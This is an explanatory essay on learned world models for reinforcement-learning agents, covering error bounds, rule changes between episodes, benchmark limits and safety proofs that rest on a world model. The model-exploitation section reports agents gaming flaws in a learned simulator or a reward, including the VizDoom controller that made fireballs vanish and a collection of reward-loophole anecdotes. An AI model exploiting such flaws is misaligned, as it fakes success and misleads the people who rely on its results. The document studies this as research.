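# Judging learned world models: why success in simulation may not carry over to a real world whose dynamics change

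## World models, episodes and changing rules

A world model is a learned predictor of what an environment will do next, given its current state and an agent's action. An agent is any program that chooses actions, such as a game player, a robot controller or a program that operates websites. A world model lets an agent predict the results of actions before taking them, which matters most when real trials are slow, expensive or dangerous. In *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, Yang (2026) argues for these reasons that agents should do most of their practice inside a learned model and use the real environment only occasionally, to collect data and check the result.

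The scheme works as long as the environment follows the rules the model has learned. Suppose an agent learns from recordings of a game with a hammer and two rocks. In every recording, hitting the grey rock produces a diamond and hitting the brown rock produces dust. Then a new episode begins on a board that looks the same, but now the grey rock gives dust and the brown rock gives the diamond. The model's predictions are now wrong, even though they were correct for every recording. An agent that treats the first dust as evidence about the rules loses a few moves, while one that keeps trusting the model may hammer the grey rock until time runs out.

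### A small game and its vocabulary

The board has three rows and three columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left cell, the brown rock is in the top-left cell and the grey rock is in the top-right. The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the agent's cell and whether the agent holds the diamond. An *observation* is the information the agent receives, which may be less than the full state. If the agent sees only its own cell and the cells beside it, its first observation shows neither rock. The agent has five *actions*, four moves and a strike, and a strike works when the agent is on a rock's cell. The *reward* is 1 for a diamond and 0 otherwise. An *episode* runs from the start until a diamond appears or the agent takes its tenth action, and then the board resets. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, such as "go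 up twice, then strike".

The *transition function* P(s'|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s' when the agent takes action a in state s. If the floor is slippery, so that a move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, then P(one cell higher | this cell, up) = 0.9 and P(this cell | this cell, up) = 0.1. The probabilities for all states and actions are the *dynamics* of the game. A world model is an estimate of these dynamics, often combined with an estimate of the rewards. A *rollout* is a sequence of the model's predictions, each starting from the state predicted before it.

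The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. If γ = 0.9, the agent never slips and the brown rock holds the diamond, going straight to that rock brings the reward with the third action, for a return of 0.9² = 0.81. If the agent first walks to the grey rock, gets dust and then crosses to the brown one, the diamond comes with the eighth action and adds only 0.9⁷, or about 0.48, to the return. The states, actions, transition function, reward function and discount factor make up a Markov decision process, the standard formal object of the field. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

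### Three forms of world model

A *latent* model predicts compressed codes for images instead of the images themselves. Ha and Schmidhuber built an early one for a car-racing game in *World Models* (2018). They recorded 10,000 episodes of random driving, trained one network to compress each video frame into 32 numbers, and trained another to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and a running memory. A controller with only 867 adjustable parameters then drove the car using the code and the memory. It averaged 906 points over 100 trials, above the 900 needed to count the game as solved. A controller of the same kind that used the code without the predictive network's memory averaged 632.

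DreamerV3, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), works on the same principle at much larger scale. At each step an encoder turns the incoming image into a code. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the past, which it updates from the previous summary, code and action. Before the new image comes in, a dynamics predictor predicts its code from this summary alone, and training moves that prediction towards the code the encoder then computes. Other networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. A decoder rebuilds the image, which keeps the code from dropping whatever is hard to predict. The system can then start from a remembered situation and predict up to 16 steps ahead in code, without new images, while its policy chooses the actions and another network estimates the return beyond that horizon. The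 policy learns from these imagined rollouts. Hafner and colleagues report that, with a single configuration, the system outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks and was the first to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch without human examples.

A *video generator conditioned on actions* predicts the pictures themselves. *DriftWorld* (2026) writes the task compactly:

o_{t+1:t+T} ~ W(· | o_{t−F:t}, a_{t:t+T−1})

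The model W takes the latest frames o and a list of proposed actions a, and predicts the frames that would follow. GameNGen, one of the systems that *BWM* (2026) surveys, predicts the next frame of a computer game from past frames and actions quickly enough for real-time play. Other systems do the same for the movements of a robot arm. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) distinguishes such models from passive generators, which only continue a video. A passive generator might convincingly continue a scene with a hammer, but an agent could not use it to compare hitting the grey rock with hitting the brown one, because it does not take actions as input. A model's prediction can also be wrong even if it shows a sharp image of a diamond.

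The remaining form is a set of *rules in words or code*, written by a language model. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) describes WorldCoder, which builds a Python program of its environment through interaction and edits the code to carry it over to a new environment. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes this from asking a language model to predict the next state directly, because the language model only writes the program, and running it gives the same result every time. The program can also be checked before use. The procedure in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) accepts a program only if it parses, has the required form and runs in isolation without violating conditions that the world must always satisfy. An accepted program adds no error of its own over a long rollout, but it is exact only relative to the rules it was asked to encode. If it contains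 the rule "grey rock gives diamond", it will apply that rule even in an episode where the rule is false, though a person can find the line and change it. A person can also find and change rules written in plain sentences, which are the kind used by DiVE, an agent that learns verbal rules from demonstrations.

### Learning from recordings and learning by acting

In *online* learning, the agent gathers experience while it trains. DreamerV3 learns this way. Its world model and policy train on stored experience while the agent keeps playing, so if the model wrongly predicts what happens when the agent strikes a rock, the next strike can provide data that contradicts the prediction. *Offline* learning uses a fixed set of recorded episodes, with no further contact with the environment. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, introduces Dreamer 4, which obtained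 diamonds in Minecraft after learning purely from offline data.

With offline learning, nobody has to run an untrained policy on a robot or a live bank account, but the model can learn only from what was recorded. If no recorded player struck the brown rock, a million more episodes of the same kind would not show what happens when one does. Yang lists the usual difficulties of learning a policy this way, such as unstable training and the need for pessimism, which means rating an action low when the data contain little about it.

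"Offline" describes only how the world model was trained. During a test, the agent still sees what its hammer does, and some agents can use that evidence without changing their trained parameters. Whether they do so is a separate question from how much data they were trained on.

### Fixed rules, and rules that change

An environment's layout can change while its dynamics stay *fixed*, and calling such an environment "changing" causes much confusion. The car-racing game generates a new track for every trial, but the car responds to steering in the same way on every track. If the rocks in the grid game moved to new cells in every episode but kept their contents, one transition function would cover all the boards, as long as the state included the rocks' positions. In both cases, every recorded episode is evidence about the same rules.

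When the dynamics *change between episodes*, some unobserved property, the *hidden context*, stays fixed within an episode but may differ in the next. In the hammer game, the context is the colour of the rock that gives the diamond. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, give more physical examples, in which an agent swings bats of different weights and lengths or handles cups that hold different amounts of liquid. Tang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mars*, built a survival game on the same idea. In one of its worlds, mining stone yields diamonds and making a table requires two diamonds. Old episodes remain useful mainly for learning which contexts are possible, since the agent can identify the current context only from the present episode.

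Dynamics that change within an episode weaken even that evidence. If the two rocks swap contents after the sixth action, what the agent learned from its third action is no longer true. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) classifies such changes by what changes, how it changes (abruptly, gradually, or with earlier conditions returning) and how much of the change the agent can observe. The paper defines change over the period in which an agent accumulates evidence, which need not coincide with an episode. For an agent that keeps its memory across resets, a change between episodes is therefore a change within its own history, and the agent must decide which memories to discard. Clearing its memory before each episode would avoid that problem, but the agent would also lose whatever earlier episodes could have taught it.

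### Formal models of a hidden context

Doshi-Velez and Konidaris extend the Markov decision process with a set Θ of possible hidden parameters and a probability distribution P_Θ over them. Each new instance b of the task (each episode, in the grid game) begins with a draw θ_b from that distribution, which stays fixed until the next instance. The transition function is T(s'|s,a,θ_b), and the reward function is the same for all instances. If the agent knew θ_b, each instance would be an ordinary Markov decision process. Because it does not, the problem is a special case of a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which part of the state is hidden. This case is easier because the hidden part does not change during the task. The wider term *contextual Markov decision process* covers families of processes indexed by a context, which the agent may or may not observe.

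The model assumes that a bounded number of parameters fully specifies the dynamics, so it cannot represent a rule that no value in Θ describes. It also assumes that the agent knows when a new instance has begun. This is obvious when the agent picks up a new bat, but may not be when a motor has worn down overnight.

This model draws the context independently for each episode, whereas real conditions tend to persist. Xie, Harrison and Finn (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity*, therefore replace the independent draws with a second transition function, p(θ^{i+1}|θ^i), which governs how the context changes from episode i to episode i+1. The context still stays fixed within an episode. They call this a *dynamic-parameter* Markov decision process and let the reward depend on the context as well. Their learning algorithm infers the context of past episodes and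 predicts the next one.

The difference can change the best policy even in the grid game. Suppose the agent knows that exactly one rock gives a diamond, but not which. If both contexts are equally likely in every episode, it should try the brown rock first, because it is nearer. The return is 0.81 if the guess is right and 0.9⁵, about 0.59, if the agent has to go on to the grey rock, so the average is 0.70. Trying the grey rock first averages 0.57. Now suppose the context carries over to the next episode with probability 0.9, and the grey rock gave the diamond last time. The expected return is now 0.64 for trying the grey rock first and 0.61 for trying the brown rock first, so the agent should start with the grey rock. An agent that treats the episodes as independent would still start with the brown rock, however well it understood the hammer.

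### Crafter and its score

Several experiments on changing rules start from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, which Hafner (2021) introduced in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*. Each episode takes place on a new map of 64 by 64 cells, with grassland, lakes, mountains and caves. The agent has 17 actions and sees only a small picture of its surroundings, four cells to either side and three up and down, with its inventory below. It must eat, drink, sleep and fend off monsters while it gathers materials and makes tools. Some of these materials and tools depend on others. For example, the agent needs an iron pickaxe to collect a diamond, and it needs a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron to make the pickaxe. An episode ends when the agent's health reaches zero, or after 10,000 steps.

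The game defines 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it unlocks each of them in an episode, and gains or loses 0.1 for each health point that it regains or loses. Crafter also has a summary score. Let s_i be the percentage of episodes in which the agent unlocks achievement i at least once, and let N = 22. Then

S = exp( (1/N) · Σ ln(1 + s_i) ) − 1

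Averaging the logarithms gives rare successes at hard tasks more weight than further gains at easy ones. If there were only two achievements, an agent that collected wood in 90% of episodes and never collected a diamond would score √(91 × 1) − 1 = 8.5. Collecting wood in 95% of episodes would raise the score to √(96 × 1) − 1 = 8.8, while collecting a diamond in 1% of episodes instead would raise it to √(91 × 2) − 1 = 12.5. A plain average would favor the improvement in wood, giving it 47.5 and the diamond 45.5.

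A score of 10% therefore does not mean that an agent completes a tenth of the tasks. DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, scored 10.0% in Hafner's first tests. It collected wood in 92.7% of episodes but never obtained iron or a diamond. Human experts scored 50.5%. Score and average return can also rank agents differently. PPO, a common learning method without a world model, had a higher score than Rainbow, another such method (4.6% against 4.3%), but a lower average return (4.2 against 5.0). Results varied enough between training runs that neither difference is strong evidence.

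Scores also depend on which episodes are counted. Hafner counts every episode in the first million steps of training, so his score depends on how fast an agent learns as well as on its final skill. Tang and colleagues use the same formula for Mars but apply it to separate trials after training, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. In Crafter, the maps change from episode to episode while the rules stay fixed. Mars varies the rules by altering the terrain, the conditions of survival and the dependencies between tasks.

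## How errors in the model become wrong decisions

An agent that plans with a world model picks the policy with the highest predicted return. This choice is sound if the predicted return is close to the real one for every policy the agent might consider, because the model then ranks policies roughly as the real environment would. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, compare this condition with stricter and looser ones. A model that reproduced every detail of the environment would meet it, but planning does not need that much detail. For example, a model can leave out the static on a television in the room and still value every policy correctly. Predicting only the best achievable return is not enough. Suppose the agent in the hammer game started in the middle of the bottom row, equally far from both rocks.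 A model that swapped the rocks' contents would predict the best return exactly (0.9³, or about 0.73), but the agent would go to the wrong rock.

Developers use a model because they cannot try every policy in the real environment. They can measure the model's error one step at a time. Kearns and Singh introduced the *simulation lemma* in 2002, which uses a limit on that one-step error to limit the error in the model's estimate of a policy's return.

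### The simulation lemma

The lemma measures one-step error by *total variation distance*, the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If a move on the slippery floor succeeds with probability 0.9 and the model predicts 0.88, the distance is 0.02.

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and R, that the model has the rewards right, and that its prediction is within ε of the truth for every state and action. Take any policy. Let V(s) be its *value* in state s, meaning the expected return from there on, and let V̂(s) be its value in the model. Each is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Subtracting one from the other cancels the reward and leaves two terms, where P and P̂ are the real and modelled transition probabilities under the policy:

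V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ [P(s'|s) − P̂(s'|s)] V̂(s') + γ Σ P(s'|s) [V(s') − V̂(s')]

The first term is the effect of one wrong prediction. No value is below 0 or above R/(1−γ), the return from collecting R forever, so moving ε of the probability from one state to another changes the average by at most εR/(1−γ). The second term is the error inherited from the next state. If Δ is the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state, this term is at most γΔ. Therefore

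Δ ≤ γεR/(1−γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γεR/(1−γ)²

1/(1−γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, or 100 when γ = 0.99. It appears twice because a mistake can happen at any of those steps and can spoil every later step.

With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and R = 1, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The largest possible return is 100, so the bound is almost useless for a model that is off by one percentage point per step. Reducing ε to 0.0001 lowers the bound to about 1. Errors in predicted rewards matter less, since an error of 0.01 in every reward adds at most 1 to the gap. Some papers include an extra factor of 2 in the bound. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), for example, allows rewards from −R to R, which doubles the range of possible values.

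Part of the looseness comes from the proof. The recursion charges for a fresh ε at every step, even when the real and the modelled futures have already separated. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much the two futures still overlap. After t steps the overlap is at least (1−ε)^t. With ε = 0.01 that is 37% after 100 steps, whereas adding up the errors would leave nothing. For R = 1 and correct rewards, their bound is

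1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε))

For the same two cases, this bound gives about 50 instead of 99, and about 0.98 instead of 0.99. It can't be tightened without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. Their example amounts to a machine that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and a model in which the machine has a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. Although each one-step prediction is 99% right, the model values the machine at about 50, when its true value is 100.

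The loss from using the model to choose a policy is at most twice the bound for a single policy, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks. At ε = 0.01, this doubled bound again covers nearly the whole range of returns. The lemma covers only errors in predicting states and rewards. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds errors in observation, memory, planning, execution and later updates, and concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish that a system is safe.

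### Why planning often works anyway

The bound assumes the worst error at every state, including states the agent never enters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version that instead uses the average error over the states and actions that the policy visits inside the model. For example, a model of the grid game can predict the right-hand column very badly without harming an agent that goes straight up to the brown rock.

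This average depends on the policy, but recordings cover only the situations that a different policy reached. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a form of the lemma for this case, with one term for the model's error on the recorded data and another for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. A low error on recordings of cautious driving is therefore good evidence that the model is accurate for cautious driving, but weaker evidence that it is accurate for bolder driving.

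Agents also replan. An agent that looks ten steps ahead, takes one action, observes the result and plans again never relies on a hundred-step prediction. At ε = 0.01, the real and modelled futures still overlap by at least 90% after ten steps. According to the survey, some methods keep their rollouts below about ten steps because the bound grows rapidly with the horizon. The agent then needs another way to estimate what happens after the rollout ends, and that estimate can also be wrong.

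Replanning updates the agent's estimate of its current state, but does not by itself correct a false rule in its model. An agent that replans after every action may therefore keep making the same mistake.

### A minimum error when the rules change

So far ε has measured how well the model fits the environment it will be used in. When the dynamics change between episodes, the fit to the old environment and the error in the new one come apart. Let P_old be the rules behind the recordings, P_new the rules of the current episode, and d the total variation distance for a given state and action. By the triangle inequality, the distance from P_old to P_new cannot exceed the distance from P_old to the model plus the distance from the model to P_new. Rearranging gives

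d(P_new, P̂) ≥ d(P_new, P_old) − d(P_old, P̂)

The last term is the fitting error, which more data and longer training can reduce. But reducing it only raises the model's minimum error under the new rules. If moves succeeded with probability 0.9 in the recordings and succeed with probability 0.7 now, the rules are 0.2 apart. A model within 0.02 of the old rules is wrong by between 0.18 and 0.22 under the new ones, and a perfect fit to the old rules is wrong by exactly 0.2. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.2 at every step, even Lobel and Parr's tighter bound allows a gap of about 95 out of 100. For the two rocks, the rules are as far apart as they can be, so a model that has learned the old contents perfectly assigns probability 0 to what the hammer now produces.

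This minimum applies to the prediction error, not to the loss of reward. If every move becomes equally slippery, the nearer rock is still the better one to try first, and a new rule about an object the agent never touches does not reduce its reward. The inequality also assumes that the model's prediction depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier in the episode. Training such a model on both versions of the game does not remove the error. With equal numbers of recordings from each version, it would learn that each rock gives a diamond half the time, which is wrong by 0.5 in every episode. A model that also uses earlier events in the episode can do better, because once one rock has given dust, it can predict a diamond from the other.

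### Model exploitation

Even when the rules stay fixed, searching for a good policy makes the model's errors more harmful, because the agent tends to choose policies whose returns the model overestimates. Suppose a hundred plans would each return 0.5, and the model's estimates are spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent will pick a plan with an estimate close to 0.6 and get a return of 0.5. In the extreme case, called *model exploitation*, actions score well only because the model is wrong about them.

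High average accuracy does little to prevent wrong decisions. The grid game has nine cells and five actions, or 45 combinations. A model that was right about 44 of them but wrongly predicted a diamond for striking the bare floor next to the starting cell would be 98% accurate, and the agent would strike that floor in every episode. Dann and colleagues make the general point that training minimises the average error over the recorded states, while the agent's success depends on the worst error it can reach and use.

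Ha and Schmidhuber ran into the problem in 2018 in their second experiment, which used a scenario in the shooting game VizDoom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent moves left or right to avoid them. The score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average over 100 consecutive episodes is above 750. As they had for car racing, they built the world model from recordings of random play. This time the predictive network also learned to predict whether the agent would die, so the model could completely replace the game. They then trained a controller with 1,088 parameters entirely inside the model.

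In early runs, the controller found ways of moving that kept the monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball did begin to form, the agent moved in a way that made it vanish. These movements didn't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber's first explanation is that the agent had reached situations unlike anything in the recordings, where the model's predictions were unreliable. Their second is that the controller could read the predictive network's internal memory, much like a player who can see the game engine's memory, and so could learn which movements put that memory into a state that favored the agent.

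To remedy this, they made the learned game more random. The predictive network outputs a probability distribution over next codes, and a setting called the *temperature*, τ, controls how random the samples from it are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 episodes of the real game.

| Temperature τ | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
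| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers earned nearly perfect scores in the learned game but did no better in the real game than an agent that moved at random, which averaged 210. At τ = 0.10, the model almost always sampled the most likely future, so fireballs never appeared and any policy survived, even without a trick. Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back and made precise tricks unreliable, but at τ = 1.30 the learned game was too hard for the agent to learn much from it.

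Choosing the temperature by its score in the learned game would have led to 0.10, the worst setting in the real game. The best setting had the second-lowest score in the learned game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify it only because they could test on the real game and its rules never changed. Added randomness makes an agent more cautious about the model's errors in general, but it provides no information about which rules will change.

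Dann and colleagues train the model against policies that exploit its errors. One player searches for the policy whose predicted and real returns differ most, and the other adjusts the model to shrink that difference. They prove that finding the worst policy is equivalent to an ordinary reinforcement learning problem whose reward is an estimate of the model's one-step error, so they can search for it with standard methods. In their control experiments, this training cut prediction error in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in the simulator came close to the best real performance. The method has to collect new real data where the search finds errors. This is impossible in offline learning, where methods usually penalise uncertain predictions instead. The method also compares the model with only one real environment, so it does not remove the minimum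 error under changed rules.

Agents exploit flaws in hand-written tasks in a similar way. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 accounts from researchers of learning systems that found unexpected solutions, many of them loopholes in a reward or a simulator. These are anecdotes, so they do not show how often this happens, but they come from many subfields and include recent systems built on large pretrained models. An agent that exploits a loophole in a reward still earns that reward in the environment it trained in, but a loophole in a world model stops working as soon as the agent leaves the model.

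### Whether a capable agent can do without a world model

One way to avoid these problems might be to train a policy directly by trial and error, with no world model to be wrong. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that for sufficiently general agents this is not a real escape. Their agent receives a goal made up of subgoals in a given order, such as "reach this cell, then strike". The number of subgoals is the goal's *depth*. The agent counts as competent at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least (1−δ) times the best achievable chance. The theorem then states that anyone who can query the agent's policy can reconstruct each transition probability P with an error of at most

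√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

The proof relies on giving the agent a choice between two goals. Suppose the task is to attempt a slippery move ten times. The agent can aim for "more than k successes" or "at most k successes", and its first action signals which it chose. If the true success rate is 0.9, a perfect agent picks "more than 8" over "at most 8", but "at most 9" over "more than 9". This switch shows that the agent treats nine successes in ten as typical, which reveals the probability without anyone having to look inside the agent.

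For that move and δ = 0.1, the bound shrinks slowly, from 0.14 at depth 11 to 0.014 at depth 1,001. Reducing it to 0.0001, the error that made the simulation lemma informative at γ = 0.99, would require a depth of about 20 million, although the real error may be much smaller than the bound. The result also requires goals that reach beyond the next step. A second theorem shows that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

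Richens and colleagues also tested the reconstruction on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Agents with more training data could handle deeper goals, and the average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. The error fell this way even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which the theorem's assumptions rule out. The environment was tiny, so the test supports the mathematics more than any claim about robots or language models.

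The theorem assumes that the environment is finite and fully observed, that every state can be reached from every other, and that the transition probabilities stay constant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and to agents that sometimes act at random, and it needs far fewer goals, but it still assumes constant probabilities. The theorem shows that the policy contains the information but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan. An agent that can reach every goal on a board where the brown rock holds the diamond has an accurate model of that board in this sense, but it may still fail when a different rock holds the diamond.

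An earlier theorem does deal with changed environments. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes good decisions under a large set of changes to its surroundings must have learned an approximate *causal model*, which predicts the effects of intervening on a variable as well as which variables go together. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. To do well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. In the proof, Richens and Everitt find the mixtures of changes at which the agent's best decision switches and work back from these to the causal relations. The smaller the agent's losses, the more accurate the model one can recover.

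This theorem rests on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and its decision must not affect the environment, which excludes Markov decision processes and therefore the hammer game. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove the second condition, but they have not proved it. They also assume that the agent knows what has changed. This does not weaken their conclusion, since an agent that copes without being told could also cope if told. It does matter for the converse, which they also prove. A good causal model is enough to find good decisions once the change is known, but in an episode with a hidden context, the agent still has to find out which change has occurred.

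Richens and colleagues combine the two results and conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. A test that changes the goals but not the rules is therefore easier than one that changes the rules, and passing the first does not show that an agent would pass the second.

### Safety proofs that rest on a world model

A mistaken world model is more serious when people use it to certify that a system is safe. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee instead of a record of passed tests. Their scheme has a world model that describes the effects of the system's actions, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that either proves that the system meets the specification according to the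 world model or bounds the probability that it does. They point out that tests also depend on assumptions. A million safe miles by a self-driving car may stop being good evidence if other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars. They expect powerful AI systems to cause such shifts themselves.

A proof covers only the world the model describes. If the rocks switch, a plan to strike the grey one can fail even though the proof is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the real world may be too complex to model well enough.

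Dalrymple and colleagues first suggest that the model should include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n, the same expression that Lobel and Parr use for overlapping futures. With ε = 0.0001, this lower bound is 90% over 1,000 steps and 37% over 10,000. The bound depends on an accurate ε, and an ε measured under the old rules is no longer valid after they change. For uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list possible behaviours and that the verifier check every one. This works well in the hammer game, where the plan "strike the brown rock, then the grey one if necessary" produces a diamond within six actions in both contexts if the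 agent never slips. The proof would still fail in a context missing from the list, such as one in which both rocks give dust.

They also argue that the most worrying scenarios involve AI systems that carry out complicated plans reliably, which is possible only if the world is predictable enough to model. This supports the claim that an adequate model can exist, but not that the people writing the proof would have it. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the model from the capable agent, which relies on their assumption that the rules stay constant.

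The third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right, and it is useful in practice because people can check explicit assumptions while the system runs. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the modelled conditions still hold, and hand control to a simpler backup system with weaker assumptions when those conditions are about to fail. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) goes further and proposes agents that learn both a predictive model and a symbolic version of it that a verifier can analyse, and that revise both as they act. This is a research programme, and so far the evidence for it consists of separate results on its parts.

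When the context is hidden, a monitor may not detect a change in time. If the two boards look the same until the first blow, no monitor can tell them apart before the agent strikes. In the hammer game the agent only loses a few moves, but where the first mistake would cause an accident, the plan has to be safe under every rule that might apply.

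## Choosing a test environment and knowing what games leave out

A test reveals only the errors its environment can provoke. If the floor never gets slippery during the test, an agent that cannot cope with slippery floors can still pass. Researchers do much of this testing in games, which make it quick and precise but leave out much of what makes real settings difficult.

### Why researchers test in games

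The usual choice is the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) calls by far the most used benchmark in reinforcement learning. A game resets quickly, and losing does no damage. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) reports about 18,000 evaluation runs. If each run took a robot five minutes, the evaluation would take 1,500 hours, plus the time needed to put everything back in place.

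Games also let testers check a model's predictions against the truth. In the hammer game, anyone can write down the true transition probabilities for every cell. The source code of the Atari games is not public, but a tester can read the position of every important object from the game's memory. Nobody has a list of transition probabilities for a warehouse. A game's score is also exact, so two laboratories that test the same agent do not have to argue about what counts as success.

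Yang attributes the gap between superhuman play in games and the slower progress of robots mainly to the resources that acting requires. But acting in games requires few resources partly because of what games leave out, and some of those omissions can also make an agent look better than it is.

### How a missing property inflates a score

Suppose a robot carries bins from shelves to packing stations in a warehouse where people also work. Its developers test it in a grid game, where it occupies one cell and earns a reward of 1 for each bin it delivers. The layout changes every episode, but each move takes the robot exactly one cell. In this game, the robot delivers 98% of the bins.

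The game's rules never change without warning. In the warehouse, someone polishes the floor overnight, and the robot's stopping distance changes without warning. An agent that has memorised the old stopping distance and one that measures it each morning would both score 98% in the game, but only the second could adjust to the polished floor.

Games leave out *irreversible mistakes* because they reset. Suppose the agent topples a shelf in one delivery out of 500. In the game, this lowers the average by 0.2 percentage points. At 200 deliveries a day, a real warehouse has a 67% chance of getting through a day without a toppled shelf, and about a 13% chance of getting through a five-day week. Resets also make learning easier, since the agent can topple a thousand shelves to learn what makes them fall. An agent that learns to use a computer on someone's live account has no reset, and Yang warns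 that it could move real money or do other things that nobody can undo.

Games rarely have *noisy or missing sensor readings*. The robot's camera collects dust and its scanner misses some labels, so the robot may be wrong about which state it is in even if its model correctly predicts what follows from every state. A game that provides exact observations can't test for this kind of error. Some games hide information, as Crafter does with distant cells, but that doesn't test how a model handles wrong readings of nearby ones.

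Real *rewards* may arrive late, and people may disagree about them. Yang explains that delay makes learning harder because training keeps changing the agent's policy while it waits for an action's result, so the result eventually describes a policy the agent no longer follows. The usual correction weights each recorded action by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. If fifty updates each raise the probability of a rare action by 5%, the ratio grows to about 11, and if each lowers it by 5%, the ratio shrinks to 0.08. A few recorded actions then dominate the learning. A game that rewards each bin on delivery avoids this problem. Its rules also define success, whereas people in a warehouse might disagree about whether a bin that arrives on time with a broken jar inside counts.

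*Other people who adapt* are absent from most single-player games. The opponent in Pong, the Atari version of table tennis, moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so an agent can treat it as part of the environment's fixed dynamics. Warehouse workers, however, may notice that the robot always gives way and start walking in front of it, so the robot's policy changes the dynamics it has to predict. The resulting delays would not appear in a grid game without workers.

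*Rare events* are hard to catch in testing. A test of 30 episodes has a 0.3% chance of including an event that occurs once in 10,000 episodes. Even 1,000 independent episodes without a failure are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Longer tests help only if the event can happen in the test environment. If nobody programmed a spilled pallet into the grid game, a million episodes would contain no spills.

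### Limiting the claim to what the test contained

To avoid claiming too much, a developer can list the properties of the intended setting before seeing any results, preferably with people who work there. The developer can then mark which properties the test contains and consider how the absence of each of the others could have raised the score. The published claim should cover only the properties that the test contained. For the warehouse robot, the list might look like this.

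| Property of the warehouse | In the grid game? | How to add it |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts the robot has not seen | Yes | – |
| Stopping distance changes overnight | No | Draw a slip probability for each episode and hide it from the agent |
| A toppled shelf stays toppled | No | Carry the damage over to later episodes |
| Dusty camera, unread labels | No | Corrupt or delete some observations |
| Complaints about damage arrive days later | No | Withhold part of the reward until later episodes |
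| Workers adjust to the robot | No | Let people or a second learning agent control the workers |
| Spills and power cuts | No | Stage them deliberately and report them separately |

The agent delivered 98% of the bins on unseen layouts, with fixed movement, exact observations, immediate rewards and nobody else on the floor. That does not support the claim that it can run a warehouse, but it is still informative, because an agent that failed in these conditions would be unlikely to manage in harder ones.

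Suppose the developers now add a hidden slip probability between 0 and 10%, and the agent still delivers 95%. They can extend the claim to hidden slip probabilities in that range, but not to a slip probability of 30% or to a floor that changes halfway through a delivery. They should also test some properties together. A robot with a clear camera can infer from one overshoot that the floor has changed. If the camera is dusty, the apparent overshoot might be a camera error, so an agent that can handle either problem by itself may fail when both occur.

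The list of what a game leaves out includes only the omissions somebody thought of. A developer can use it to avoid claims that ignore those omissions, but not to show that nothing else is missing.

### HackAtari

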